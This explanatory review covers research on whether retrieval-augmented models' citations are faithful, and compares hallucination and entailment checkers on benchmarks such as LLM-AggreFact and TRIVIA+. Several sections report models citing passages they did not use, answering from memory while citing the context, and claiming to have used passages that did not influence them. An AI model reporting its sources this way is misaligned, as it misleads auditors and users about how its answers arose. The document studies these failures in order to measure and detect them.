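A faithful answer and a correct but post-rationalised one can be identical. Citation recall and precision cannot distinguish them, because both measure only whether the cited passages support the answer. To test faithfulness, researchers have to change the passages and see whether the output changes.

### The first probe

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. The model answered questions from Natural Questions (NQ), a set of real user queries, using five Wikipedia passages for each. The researchers then appended a short phrase from the answer, typically two to four tokens, to another passage and ran the model again. A phrase such as "Emperor penguin" makes no claim by itself, so a model that cites a passage because of the added phrase is probably matching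 words.

When the phrase was in a random passage, the model cited that passage for the statement 12 percent of the time. The rate was 57 percent for passages the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55 percent for passages it had cited for something else. The paper's headline figure, that up to 57 percent of citations lack faithfulness, is the highest of these three rates.

These rates cover only the 63 to 70 percent of reruns in which the original statement reappeared. The researchers also ran no control, so they could not say how often the model would have cited the same passage without the planted phrase.

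### A repeat with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added the control and used a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with about 7 billion parameters. They gave the model five numbered passages and told it to use only those and to end each sentence with exactly one citation. The experiment has four steps.

1. The model answers the question.
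2. A program copies four consecutive words from one sentence of the answer and adds them to the end of a passage that the sentence did not cite.
3. The model answers the same question again from the altered passages.
4. The program finds the sentence in the new answer that best matches the original and checks whether it now cites the altered passage.

The passage that the model first cited stays in the prompt, so the citation has no need to move.

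One question was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model answered Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, from an article about him. Passage 4, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, mentioned neither the actor nor the film. The program then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of passage 4. On the second run, the model gave the same answer but cited passage 4.

Khan and Bhuyan measure the effect of planting as a difference:

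Attr = P(cite | planted) − P(cite | control)

The first term is how often the model cites the passage with the planted words. The second is how often it cites the passage without them, with everything else the same. The attributable rate is the difference between the two, which is the part of the citation rate that the planted words caused.

In the main variant, the words go into a retrieved passage that the answer did not cite. Removing them restores the original prompt exactly. Because the model always picks its most probable next token, it then reproduces the original answer, which did not cite the passage for this sentence. The control rate is therefore zero by construction, and the raw rate equals the attributable rate.

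A second variant plants the words in a passage that the answer already cites for a different sentence. If the program counts a citation of that passage anywhere in the new answer, the control rate is 100 percent, because the experiment selects only passages that the original answer cites. After planting, 79 to 90 percent of the new answers cited the passage, a fall of 10 to 21 points from the control rate. Without a control, these figures would look like widespread post-rationalisation. When the program counts only citations on the matching sentence, the control rate is close to zero and the rate attributable to planting is 11 to 20 percent.

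The third variant replaces one of the uncited passages with a passage from an unrelated question and adds the planted words to it. Because this changes two things at once, the researchers needed a control with the unrelated passage but no planted words. In that control, the models cited the unrelated passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

The table gives the attributable rates for the main variant. The baseline is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the other three models are search agents that other teams trained from it.

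| Dataset | Baseline, citations that moved | Baseline | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 52 of 371 | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 29 of 319 | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 64 of 433 | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 25 of 864 | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

On the three datasets built from Wikipedia, the baseline's citation moved for 145 of 1,123 sentences, about one in eight. The rate was much lower for every model on RAGTruth, which uses web text and has longer answers. Khan and Bhuyan could not tell whether the text source or the answer length was responsible, so a rate from one dataset should not be treated as a general property of a model.

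The highest of these rates is still far below 57 percent. The first study's lack of a control probably doesn't explain the gap, since the control rate for an uncited passage should have been near zero there too. Leaving out reruns that lack the original statement raises the rate somewhat. The citation format may matter more, though neither team tested this. Command R+ could attach several citations to one phrase, so it could add the altered passage to those it already cited. Qwen could give only one, so it had to drop the original passage to cite the altered one.

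### Agents trained for correct answers

Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search were trained with reinforcement learning. During training, each agent searches and answers many questions, and a program rewards it when its final answer matches a reference. Khan and Bhuyan wanted to know whether this training also makes citations more faithful. All three agents started from the same Qwen model, so comparing them with that model isolates the effect of the training.

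The researchers found no improvement. Search-R1 and ReSearch differed from the baseline by −1.6 to +4.3 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. R-Search had a higher rate than the baseline on all four datasets. Its 3.0-point difference on RAGTruth was statistically significant, but not after the researchers changed the variant or the way of counting. The lack of improvement is unsurprising because the reward does not depend on which passage the agent cites.

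The design had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 7 percentage points. A fall of that size would have halved the baseline's rate on NQ and HAGRID, but it was impossible on RAGTruth, where the baseline's rate was only 2.9 percent. The experiment therefore makes a large improvement unlikely but does not rule out a modest one.

The agents also worked under unfamiliar conditions. They had learned to run their own searches over several rounds, but here they received five fixed passages and had to answer at once. Search-R1 declined to answer 42 percent of the NQ questions, against 30 percent for the baseline, and the questions it skipped may have been harder to answer with correct citations. The comparison also can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of other kinds of training on the same data.

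### What a moved citation means

The planting experiment shows that a few copied words can attract a citation. A study of another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, suggests why. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) ran the model on the same question with a relevant and an irrelevant document, then copied internal activations from one run into the other to see which ones changed its tendency to cite. An important early signal was whether the name in the question also appeared in the document. The model's internal state when it wrote the answer was not among the strongest influences on the citation. They conclude that citing may run in parallel with answering and rely on shallow matching. The separation of the two processes is a hypothesis, because they did not trace how the model produced the answer.

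A rate of 14 percent does not mean that 14 percent of citations in ordinary answers are unfaithful, because real passages rarely end in a fragment of the answer. A citation that does not change after planting could also be post-rationalised, if the generator answered from memory and then matched its answer to the right passage. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing the altered passage could count as following the instruction to answer from the passages, since that passage now contains the words of the claim. They did not check by hand how often this explanation applies. They also always planted text at the end of a passage, a position that may itself attract citations.

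The experiment provides little evidence about where the answer came from. In the Joker example, the model could have taken Ledger's name from passage 1 and then cited passage 4.

### Answers that come from memory

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether models answer from the passages they are given or from memory. They took a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the model's answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages, and asked the question again. If the model repeated the old number, it had answered from memory. Asked when the Seljuk Empire began, Qwen2.5-7B answered 1037 and cited two passages, although the altered passages gave 1866. Asked when Apple made the first iPhone, it followed the altered passages and answered 1967.

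Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory in 8.2 percent of the cases that the researchers could classify. Across six models, the rate ranged from 1.2 percent for the smallest, which has half a billion parameters, to 15.7 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6 percent when the planted year was two to five years from the real one and 16.3 percent when it was more than a century away. Some of the answers counted as memory are therefore cases where the model sensibly rejected an implausible date.

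An early version of the experiment changed the text of the passages but not their titles. A model could still read "2016" in the title "2016 Summer Olympics", and the test counted the answer as coming from memory. Correcting this mistake cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7 to 8.2 percent.

The four larger models included a citation in 89 to 100 percent of their answers from memory, about the same share as in their answers from the passages. The presence of a citation therefore does not indicate whether an answer came from memory or from the passages.

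Abbas and colleagues also tested whether four NLI models could detect which answers came from memory, and the results were no better than chance. Their explanation is that a generator answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer, so a support check passes. That is true of ordinary passages, but the altered passages in this experiment contradicted the answers from memory, and a good entailment checker should have detected the contradiction. One NLI model even gave the answers from memory by Qwen2.5-7B a higher average entailment score than the answers that followed the passages. Checking whether the answer's number appeared in the cited passage would have worked far better, since it appeared for 96.5 percent of the cited answers that followed the passages and for none of the 35 from memory. The NLI models' poor results are at least partly evidence that they fail to detect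 a changed date, which is a weakness in hallucination detection too.

Comparing the generator's probabilities for the disputed number with and without the passages gave a better signal, but it mostly showed whether the model already had the fact stored. Of 220 answers that Qwen2.5-7B could also produce without passages, 191 still changed when the passages changed. At most 45 percent of the flags were right, so flagging answers on this signal would have mislabelled more answers than it corrected.

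### When an auditor needs to know

If the generator writes the €60 meals limit from memory and cites passage 1, which also gives €60, the sentence is not a hallucination, because the context supports it. Unfaithful citations therefore make citations much less reliable as a record of how an answer arose, but affect their value as evidence of support far less.

When a citation moves to a passage that does not support the sentence, the support step of a citation check should catch it. The cartoon summary does not establish who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, even with the four extra words. Khan and Bhuyan worry that the familiar wording would reassure a reader. It could indeed mislead someone who skims, or a program that counts shared words.

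An employee who wants to know the meals limit only needs to check passage 1. An auditor may also need to know whether the model used the passage, because the rules may require some decisions, such as court judgments or insurance claims, to rest on particular documents. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested seven models on legal tasks with the case in the prompt. The models had to give a verdict and name the legal authority behind it, such as an article of the European Convention on Human Rights. The researchers then replaced that authority with an unrelated one and left the facts unchanged. The models named the right authority in 67 to 100 percent of answers, but replacing it changed the verdict in only 30 to 77 percent of cases on two tasks built from court decisions. On a third task, where the placeholder "Doe v. Roe" replaced the name of a precedent, the verdict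 changed in at most 22 percent of cases.

An unchanged verdict is not always a fault, because the same facts may violate neither of two articles, and a case excerpt may contain enough to identify the right holding without the precedent's name. Still, when a model names an authority, an auditor should not accept that as proof that the verdict depended on it.

Where an answer comes from also matters when documents change. Suppose the finance department shortens the claims deadline from 30 to 20 days and updates the policy page. A generator that takes the deadline from the page will switch to 20 days, while one that has memorised an old public copy may keep answering 30. An entailment check can catch this error after it happens. To test for the risk beforehand, an auditor can change the number in a test copy and rerun the question. The auditor needs to control the passages but doesn't need access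 to the model's internals, so the company running the system can do this test, but an outside auditor of a search engine usually can't.

Asking the generator whether it used a passage is less reliable. In *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), an untrained model credited the passage in 98 percent of cases where the passage had influenced its answer, but also in 65 percent of cases where it had not. Training on counterfactual examples reduced false credit to between 21 and 38 percent, while correct credit fell to between 86 and 92 percent. Models can apparently learn to report their sources better when training targets that skill, which rewarding correct answers does not do.

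### Sensitivity to the context

Another way to look for hallucinations is to measure how much a sentence depends on the retrieved text. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, takes a finished answer and has a language model compute the probability of each token twice, once with the passages in the prompt and once without them. The score for a sentence is

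gap = average over its tokens of [log p(token | passages) − log p(token | no passages)]

If the token "60" in the meals answer had a probability of 0.8 with the passages and 0.02 without them, it would contribute log(40), or about 3.7, to its sentence's gap. A token in the unsupported sentence about receipts might go from 0.25 without the passages to 0.3 with them and contribute only 0.2. The detector flags sentences with a small gap. It can also remove one chunk of the context at a time and show the reader the chunk whose removal lowers the sentence's probability most. Three annotators judged 120 supported sentences and found that this chunk fully or partly supported 82.5 percent of them.

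Bouke compared the method with other checkers using AUC, the chance that a checker rates a random unsupported sentence as more suspicious than a random supported one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. AlignScore and MiniCheck are models trained to check facts against a text. RAGTruth contains several kinds of answer, TofuEval contains meeting summaries, and RAGBench contains short answers to questions.

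| Checker | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context sensitivity, gap only | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| Context sensitivity with a small trained classifier | 0.773 | 0.711 | 0.634 |
| NLI model, one chunk at a time | 0.721 | 0.727 | 0.636 |
| AlignScore | 0.791 | 0.783 | 0.650 |
| MiniCheck | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| LLM judge with 14 billion parameters | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

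The gap needs no labelled training data. Computed with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, it takes about one forty-seventh of the LLM judge's compute and scored 0.717 on RAGTruth. MiniCheck scored 0.831 with less than twice as much compute as the gap, so using the gap to save compute is hard to justify when a trained checker is available. Adding the sensitivity measures raised the weaker checkers' scores on RAGTruth by 0.03 to 0.07, but did not improve the LLM judge, or MiniCheck when it read the full context.

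The method makes predictable mistakes. If the scoring model could have written a supported sentence from memory, the gap is small and the sentence looks unsupported, which probably explains the poor results on short factual questions. The one-chunk-at-a-time measure can fail when two chunks contain the same fact, because removing either one changes little. The method can also miss an unsupported sentence on the same topic as the passages, because the passages can make that sentence more probable.

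The detector needs the answer, the retrieved context and any open model that gives token probabilities. It doesn't need access to the generator, so it can check answers from a closed commercial model. None of the scoring models in the experiments had written the answers, so the gap measures how much the scoring model depends on the passages, which may differ from how much the generator depended on them.

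### Signals inside the generator

Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, instead read the generator's own internal state as it writes a citation number. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, has attention layers, which bring in information from other parts of the text, and feed-forward layers, which hold much of what the model learned in training. FACTUM computes four scores from them:

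- how closely the model's representation of the citation matches the source text it attends to
- how much attention goes to the first token of the input, which models seem to use when combining information
- how strongly the feed-forward layers change the model's internal state
- whether the attention and feed-forward layers push that state in the same direction.

A small classifier turns the scores into a prediction. The researchers tested it on long reports that two Llama models wrote from up to 15 documents. On reports from the larger model, which has 8 billion parameters, the best classifier had an AUC of 0.737, compared with 0.670 for perplexity, a simple measure of how improbable the text is under the model that wrote it. The classifier caught 69 percent of the bad citations, but only a third of the citations it flagged were bad.

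Correct citations tended to come with stronger feed-forward activity. This goes against the common idea that heavy use of stored knowledge signals hallucination. Dassen and colleagues suggest that the model's memory may corroborate the source. Agreement between the two kinds of layer was higher for correct citations in the smaller model but lower in the best classifier for the larger one. Anyone using FACTUM would therefore have to refit it for each generator.

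FACTUM requires access to the generator's attention weights and hidden states, which companies that sell closed models do not provide. It also detects incorrect citations rather than unfaithful ones, because the researchers trained its classifier on labels from an LLM judge that decided whether each cited document supported the claim. A checker that reads only the claim and the document can check for incorrect citations from any generator.

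## Entailment checkers compared on the LLM-AggreFact benchmark

An entailment checker estimates whether a claim follows from a source text. Since 2024, researchers and companies have compared these checkers on LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark in which people labelled every claim as supported or unsupported.

### From two texts to a verdict

In natural language inference (NLI), the source text is the premise and the claim is the hypothesis. An NLI model outputs probabilities for entailment, contradiction and neutral, which add up to 1. If the premise is passage 1 of the meals policy and the hypothesis is "Staff must file claims within 90 days", a good model might output 0.02, 0.95 and 0.03. A hallucination detector can often use the entailment probability alone, because a claim counts as unsupported whether the source contradicts it or doesn't mention it.

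The standard NLI training sets consist mostly of single sentences, and models trained on them perform poorly on long premises. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a four-sentence document and a three-sentence summary whose last sentence the document does not support. When the NLI model processed the full document and summary together, it gave an entailment probability of 0.91. The researchers then tested each summary sentence against each document sentence.

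| Premise | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Maximum | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The program keeps the highest value in each column, because one supporting sentence is enough:

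score(claim) = max over chunks of P(entailment | chunk, claim)

With a threshold of 0.5, the first two summary sentences pass and the third fails. SummaC averages the three maxima to get 0.67 because it was built to score whole summaries, but a hallucination detector can use each maximum separately.

Taking the maximum rejects claims that follow only from two chunks together, and it also gives the model more chances to make a mistake on long sources. If the model wrongly gives a high score to 1 percent of unrelated pairs, and these errors are independent, an unsupported claim has about a 40 percent chance of passing against 50 chunks. Laban and colleagues therefore built a second version that uses the distribution of all the scores in a column. It reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4 percent on six sets of summaries, 5 points higher than earlier methods.

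AlignScore, from 2023, used longer chunks and much more training data. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) describes how AlignScore splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens and the answer into sentences, then takes the highest score each sentence gets from any chunk. A chunk that long usually contains several sentences, so the model can combine information from several sentences, but not from different chunks. The model is RoBERTa, a small language model, trained on data from seven tasks, including question answering and paraphrase detection.

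The choice of threshold can matter as much as the choice of model. On LLM-AggreFact, the second version of SummaC scored 71.3 when researchers tuned its threshold on each dataset and 62.1 when they left it at 0.5. A threshold tuned in one language may also fail in another. *XDecideBench* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) set thresholds on English text to allow 5 percent errors, but the error rate on German and French NLI questions was 7.8 to 12.4 percent. An operator should set the threshold on a labelled sample of the system's own answers.

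### How MiniCheck made its training data

A sentence in an answer often contains several facts, and each fact may depend on more than one sentence of the source. In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) found that earlier checkers handled both difficulties poorly. Labelled examples of real errors were scarce, so they used GPT-4 to help produce about 14,000 artificial ones, half starting from a claim and half from a document.

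An invented claim shows how the method that starts from a claim works: "Maria Keller runs the Oslo office and joined before 2020."

1. A language model splits the claim into atomic facts, here that Keller runs the Oslo office and that she joined before 2020.
2. GPT-4 writes two sentences for each fact, so that the fact follows only from both together. For the joining date, they might be "Keller joined in the same month as the finance director" and "The finance director joined in March 2018".
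3. GPT-4 writes a passage that includes all four sentences without stating the conclusions. This passage supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes another passage with one sentence left out, such as the one about March 2018. The program keeps it as an unsupported example if GPT-4 confirms that the joining date no longer follows.
5. The program makes shorter claims from subsets of the facts and pairs them with the passages. "Keller runs the Oslo office" is still supported by the passage without the date, while the full claim is not.

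The same claim therefore appears with two very similar passages and opposite labels, and the same passage appears with two similar claims and opposite labels. A model has to check every fact and connect the sentences that establish it, because counting shared words does not help.

The document-first method uses text written by people, which is closer to a checker's input in real use. It splits a document into three chunks, and GPT-4 summarises each in one sentence. It then deletes one sentence of a chunk at a time and uses an automatic entailment check to record which facts in the summary sentence still follow from the remaining text. The method also tests each summary sentence against the other two chunks, which may contain the same information in different words.

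Tang and colleagues added 21,000 examples from ANLI, a difficult NLI dataset, and trained three models. The best, MiniCheck-FT5, has 770 million parameters. On the ten datasets then in LLM-AggreFact, it scored 74.7, compared with 70.4 for AlignScore and 75.3 for GPT-4. It cost less than 1/400 as much as GPT-4.

Without the artificial examples, the same model scored 59.9, almost 15 points lower, but much of that loss came from a badly placed threshold. With thresholds tuned on each dataset, the gap was six points, with scores of 75.1 with the artificial examples and 69.1 without them. The artificial examples therefore improved the model's accuracy and also made the default threshold usable.

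Another test suggests that the models learned how to combine sentences, not just GPT-4's style. A model trained only on the examples that started from documents beat all the older checkers on those that started from claims, and the reverse was also true. When the researchers skipped the intermediate steps and asked GPT-4 directly for supporting and non-supporting texts, models trained on those texts did not learn to combine sentences. The intermediate steps mattered even though many labels were wrong. Three of the researchers checked 80 examples and agreed with about 80 percent of the labels.

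MiniCheck assumes that a single document can support each claim, so a program has to join two passages before testing a claim that draws on both. The model also checks each sentence on its own, so a sentence such as "She joined in 2018" doesn't identify who joined. Rewriting such sentences with GPT-4 to supply the missing context did not improve MiniCheck's benchmark score, although Tang and colleagues still think the step is necessary in general.

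### Classifiers, judges and decision models

Entailment checkers now come in three main forms.

| Form | Size | Output | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small trained classifier, such as AlignScore or MiniCheck-FT5 | 0.4 to 0.8 billion parameters | A score for the pair of texts | None |
| LLM judge, such as GPT-4o or Qwen3-32B | Usually billions to hundreds of billions | Text that a program reads as yes or no | Can write one |
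| Decision model, such as Clef or Nimble | 9 or 27 billion for those near the top of the benchmark | A probability for each permitted answer | None |

An LLM judge needs no special training and can be given instructions in plain language, such as how to treat rounded numbers, but it may not provide a usable probability. Do Rosario and Atef could not obtain token probabilities for GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI's API rejected the request. Without a usable probability, a company has to make the judge stricter by changing the prompt instead of moving a threshold.

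Decision models became a product category in September 2026, when the start-up TypeSafe released Jev. TypeSafe has not published Jev's architecture, but developers of open models have documented theirs. Rastogi and Saravia (2026), in *Small Heads, Strong Decisions*, describe how Nimble, from Bespoke Labs, labels the permitted answers A, B and so on. *Large Decision Models* reprints its prompt, which ends by requesting the letter "without reasoning or explanation" (*Large Decision Models*, 2026). The model never writes the letter. After one pass over the text, the program reads the scores that the model gives to each letter as its next token and converts them to probabilities:

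P(A) = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

If A means "supported" and scores 2.0, and B means "unsupported" and scores 0.5, the probability of support is 0.82. An NLI classifier works in much the same way, but with three fixed labels. A decision model takes the labels from the prompt, so the same model can check claims, sort emails or rate complaints.

This design needs very little beyond the language model. Rastogi and Saravia trained five components for reading out the answer, all on the same 0.6-billion-parameter language model, and the components' accuracy ranged only from 81.3 to 82.0 percent. Replacing that model with a 4-billion-parameter one added 4 points on familiar kinds of question and 11 on unfamiliar ones. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) reports that existing language models matched or exceeded Jev on decision tasks after only ordinary supervised training. It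 therefore helps a buyer comparing decision models to know which language model each one uses.

Jev can give a wrong verdict, although TypeSafe's founder wrote in the launch announcement that it "can't" hallucinate (Almeida, 2026, *Introducing System One Models and Jev*). It doesn't write sentences, so it cannot invent one. Hobbs and Hinson ran two commercial decision models, which they do not name, on every test claim in LLM-AggreFact. Averaged over the datasets, each model accepted about a third of the unsupported claims.

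### The eleven datasets

LLM-AggreFact combines datasets from other studies and reduces each example to a document, a claim and a human label. It began with ten datasets and now has eleven, with 29,320 test claims. Language models wrote almost all the claims, and nobody inserted errors on purpose. The last column below gives the lowest and highest balanced accuracy among the six models with the best averages in November 2026.

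| Dataset | Claims come from | Test claims | Unsupported | Six leading models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Answers and other texts based on sources | 16,371 | 8% | 87.0–90.5 |
| ExpertQA | Answers to experts' questions | 3,702 | 20% | 59.0–60.6 |
| LFQA | Long answers to questions | 1,911 | 41% | 82.7–89.2 |
| REVEAL | Steps in chains of reasoning | 1,710 | 77% | 88.6–91.6 |
| FactCheck-GPT | Single facts from answers | 1,566 | 76% | 77.0–80.8 |
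| ClaimVerify | Answers by AI search engines | 1,088 | 27% | 71.4–78.6 |
| TofuEval-MeetB | Meeting summaries | 772 | 19% | 79.7–83.7 |
| TofuEval-MediaS | Interview summaries | 726 | 24% | 72.4–75.3 |
| AggreFact-CNN | News summaries of several sentences | 558 | 10% | 63.9–67.8 |
| AggreFact-XSum | One-sentence news summaries | 558 | 49% | 75.5–78.6 |
| WiCE | Wikipedia sentences with citations | 358 | 69% | 82.7–87.1 |

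ClaimVerify comes from the 2023 audit of search engines, so this benchmark reuses citation judgements to test entailment checkers.

RAGTruth is the closest match to a company's RAG system. Its question-answering part pairs real web searches with answers by six models from 2023, including GPT-4 and three versions of Llama 2. Human annotators marked the hallucinations word by word. The question-answering sources are short, averaging about 1,300 characters.

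RAGTruth contains 56 percent of the claims but counts for only 9 percent of the published score, the same as WiCE with its 358 claims, because the datasets are weighted equally. Equal weighting prevents one large dataset from dominating, but it also makes the average a poor guide to performance in any particular use.

Scores vary far more between datasets than between models. All six leading models score about 90 on REVEAL and about 60 on ExpertQA, where random guessing would score 50. GPT-4 scored 59.2 on ExpertQA in 2024 and MiniCheck-FT5 scored 59.0, so the newer models have barely improved. The labels or the stored evidence may partly explain the low ExpertQA scores, since such different checkers all score about the same.

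### Standings in November 2026

The first six rows below give the highest averages on the public leaderboard when Hobbs and Hinson checked it on 15 November 2026. Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025) report the other rows in *HalluGuard*. They took most of these scores from the same leaderboard a year earlier, and ran Qwen3-32B and their own model, HalluGuard-4B, themselves.

| Model | Form | Parameters | Average | RAGTruth |
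|---|---|---|---|---|
| nimble-v4-max | Decision model | 27 billion | 79.5 | 90.5 |
| Clef | Decision model | 27 billion | 79.0 | 87.3 |
| Decider v1.2 | Decision model | 27 billion | 78.7 | 89.0 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | Decision model | Undisclosed | 78.7 | 87.0 |
| d1-ultra | Decision model | Undisclosed | 78.5 | 89.2 |
| nimble-v4 | Decision model | 9 billion | 77.8 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | LLM judge | 32 billion | 77.6 | 85.9 |
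| MiniCheck-7B | Trained checker | 7 billion | 77.4 | 84.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | LLM judge | Undisclosed | 77.2 | 86.1 |
| GPT-4o | LLM judge | Undisclosed | 75.9 | 84.3 |
| HalluGuard-4B | Trained judge | 4 billion | 75.7 | 84.0 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | LLM judge | 405 billion | 74.4 | 82.9 |

Decision models hold all the top places, but the LLM judges in the table are much older. Hobbs and Hinson also tested a current frontier language model on a tenth of the claims, and it scored 79.6, matching the top decision models. Training for the task can make up for a model's smaller size, since MiniCheck-7B beat a Llama model almost sixty times as large.

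Progress since 2024 has been modest. On the original ten datasets, nimble-v4-max averages 78.4, compared with 74.7 for MiniCheck-FT5, which has a thirty-fifth as many parameters. On AggreFact-CNN, MiniCheck-FT5 scores 69.9, higher than any of the six leaders.

A one-point gap between average scores means very little. Hobbs and Hinson resampled the test claims to estimate how far a score could vary by chance. The 95 percent interval was about two points wide for the checker they sell, which combines several models. The top five single models span only one point. Some of the uncertainty comes from small datasets. AggreFact-CNN has 57 unsupported claims, so changing the verdict on one of them moves that dataset's score by 0.9 points.

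The sample and the prompt also affect the score. Jev, the decision model that scored 73.3 in Do Rosario and Atef's comparison, has 78.7 on the leaderboard. They used their own instructions and a small sample, and their 95 percent interval ran from 68.5 to 77.9. The labels are public, so any of these models may have seen them in training.

A company choosing a checker for a RAG system would do better to look at the RAGTruth column. It shows nimble-v4-max leading Jev by 3.5 points, a difference that is probably not due to chance, since the dataset has 1,269 unsupported claims. The 9-billion-parameter nimble-v4 also beats Clef on RAGTruth, although its average over all the datasets is lower than Clef's.

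Even a checker with a balanced accuracy near 90 percent raises many false alarms when hallucinations are rare. One of the decision models that Hobbs and Hinson tested accepted 92.7 percent of RAGTruth's supported claims and caught 78.9 percent of the unsupported ones, for a balanced accuracy of 85.8 percent. Only 8 percent of the claims are unsupported, so the model produces about 1,000 correct flags and 1,100 false ones.

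### Natural errors and long sources

Chen and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, published a harder test called TRIVIA+ in May 2026. It contains 3,224 answers that three language models wrote to questions from five existing datasets, along with the source text for each answer. The researchers kept questions for which one model's answer shared few words with the reference answer, so that they would find more hallucinations for the same annotation effort.

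Eighteen annotators labelled the answers sentence by sentence after two rounds of training. In the first phase, two people labelled each sentence. If they disagreed, two more labelled it, and if there was still no clear majority, another two did. The researchers then removed the least reliable annotators and had three people label each remaining sample. An answer counted as unfaithful if any sentence was contradicted or not mentioned, and 35 percent of the answers were unfaithful by this definition.

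The task was hard for people too. Annotators' agreement beyond chance was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.46, and during training a single annotator was right about 77 percent of the time. The LLM judge in the study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, classified 75 percent of whole answers correctly. It was probably not far behind a typical annotator, though the two percentages measure slightly different things.

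Chen and colleagues report F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged answers that really contain a hallucination) and recall (the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

These are properties of a detector and are unrelated to the citation precision and recall used in the search-engine audits. The researchers compared the judge with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that they trained separately for each dataset. One of the datasets, HaluEval, contains wrong answers that GPT-3.5 was instructed to write.

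| Test answers | Fine-tuned Mistral model | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, hallucinations written to order | 0.996 | 0.825 |
| RAGTruth questions, natural hallucinations | 0.671 | 0.617 |
| TRIVIA+, natural hallucinations | 0.663 | 0.694 |
| TRIVIA+, sources under 1,000 characters | 0.725 | 0.712 |
| TRIVIA+, sources of 1,000 to 5,000 characters | 0.702 | 0.722 |
| TRIVIA+, sources over 5,000 characters | 0.504 | 0.621 |

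The fine-tuned model detected deliberately generated hallucinations almost perfectly, but its F1 on natural ones was below 0.7. In a plot of the answers' embeddings, HaluEval's hallucinations were clearly separate from its correct answers, while natural hallucinations were mixed in with the correct ones. The model could probably recognise HaluEval's wrong answers without comparing them closely with the source. MiniCheck's artificial data avoids this shortcut because the same claim appears with both labels. A vendor's claim of 99 percent accuracy on generated errors is therefore weak evidence of how a checker will perform on real answers.

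Part of the difference between the datasets comes from how F1 is calculated. Flagging every answer gives an F1 of 0.67 on HaluEval, where half the answers are hallucinated, but only 0.52 on TRIVIA+. The fine-tuned model also had an advantage because the researchers chose its threshold on the test data, so its true scores are probably somewhat lower.

On sources of more than 5,000 characters, the fine-tuned model's F1 fell to 0.504. If hallucinations are about as common there as in the rest of TRIVIA+, this score is no better than flagging everything would get. The model's training excluded the longest 16 percent of examples because they did not fit, which may explain some of the fall. The LLM judge also lost accuracy on these longer sources, but by less.

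Scores fell less for both decision models that Hobbs and Hinson tested, from about 80 on documents under 200 words to between 74 and 75 on those of 800 words or more, although the mix of datasets also changes with length. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so a current judge would probably do better on TRIVIA+, but these results suggest that long documents are still difficult.

The retrieved text in a RAG system can easily reach that length, since ten passages of 100 words come to about 6,000 characters. Testing a claim against one passage at a time keeps the input short, but it brings back the problems with taking the maximum score. One compromise is to score the passages separately, then join the best two or three and test the claim again, so the checker can combine evidence without reading the whole context.

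### Checkers from the same model family

A checker that ignores the citations is not necessarily independent of the generator's model family. A 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues found that LLM judges prefer their own text, according to do Rosario and Atef.

A judge model may prefer summaries from its own model family for their style, or because they are better, and still detect a wrong date in them. A researcher could test whether this preference affects fact checking by giving several judges the same human-labelled claims from several generators, and seeing whether each judge wrongly accepts more unsupported claims from its own family than the other judges do. RAGTruth would suit this test because its answers come from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral models.

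Chen and colleagues also measured how much a checker's score rises when a similar model supplies the labels. They had an LLM judge label the TRIVIA+ test answers and treated its labels as correct. A second judge, given the same instructions plus three worked examples, scored an F1 of 0.929 against those labels but only 0.692 against the human ones. The fine-tuned Mistral model's score rose much less, from 0.663 against the human labels to 0.708 against the judge's. The two judges shared instructions as well as a type of model, so model similarity alone may not explain the difference. But two checkers this similar mostly make the same mistakes, so their agreement is poor evidence that a claim is supported.

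Decision models from different companies can also share a base model. Šuppa and Kopčan list Qwen3.8-27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, as the base of both Cloudflare's Clef and version 1.1 of Perplexity's Decider. They verified this for Clef and relied on Perplexity's statement for Decider. Microsoft's Decision-1 and the smaller Clef-flash are both built on another Qwen model. A company that wants a second opinion on Clef's verdicts should therefore choose a checker with a different base, as should a company whose generator is a Qwen model.

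### Finding the passage behind a score

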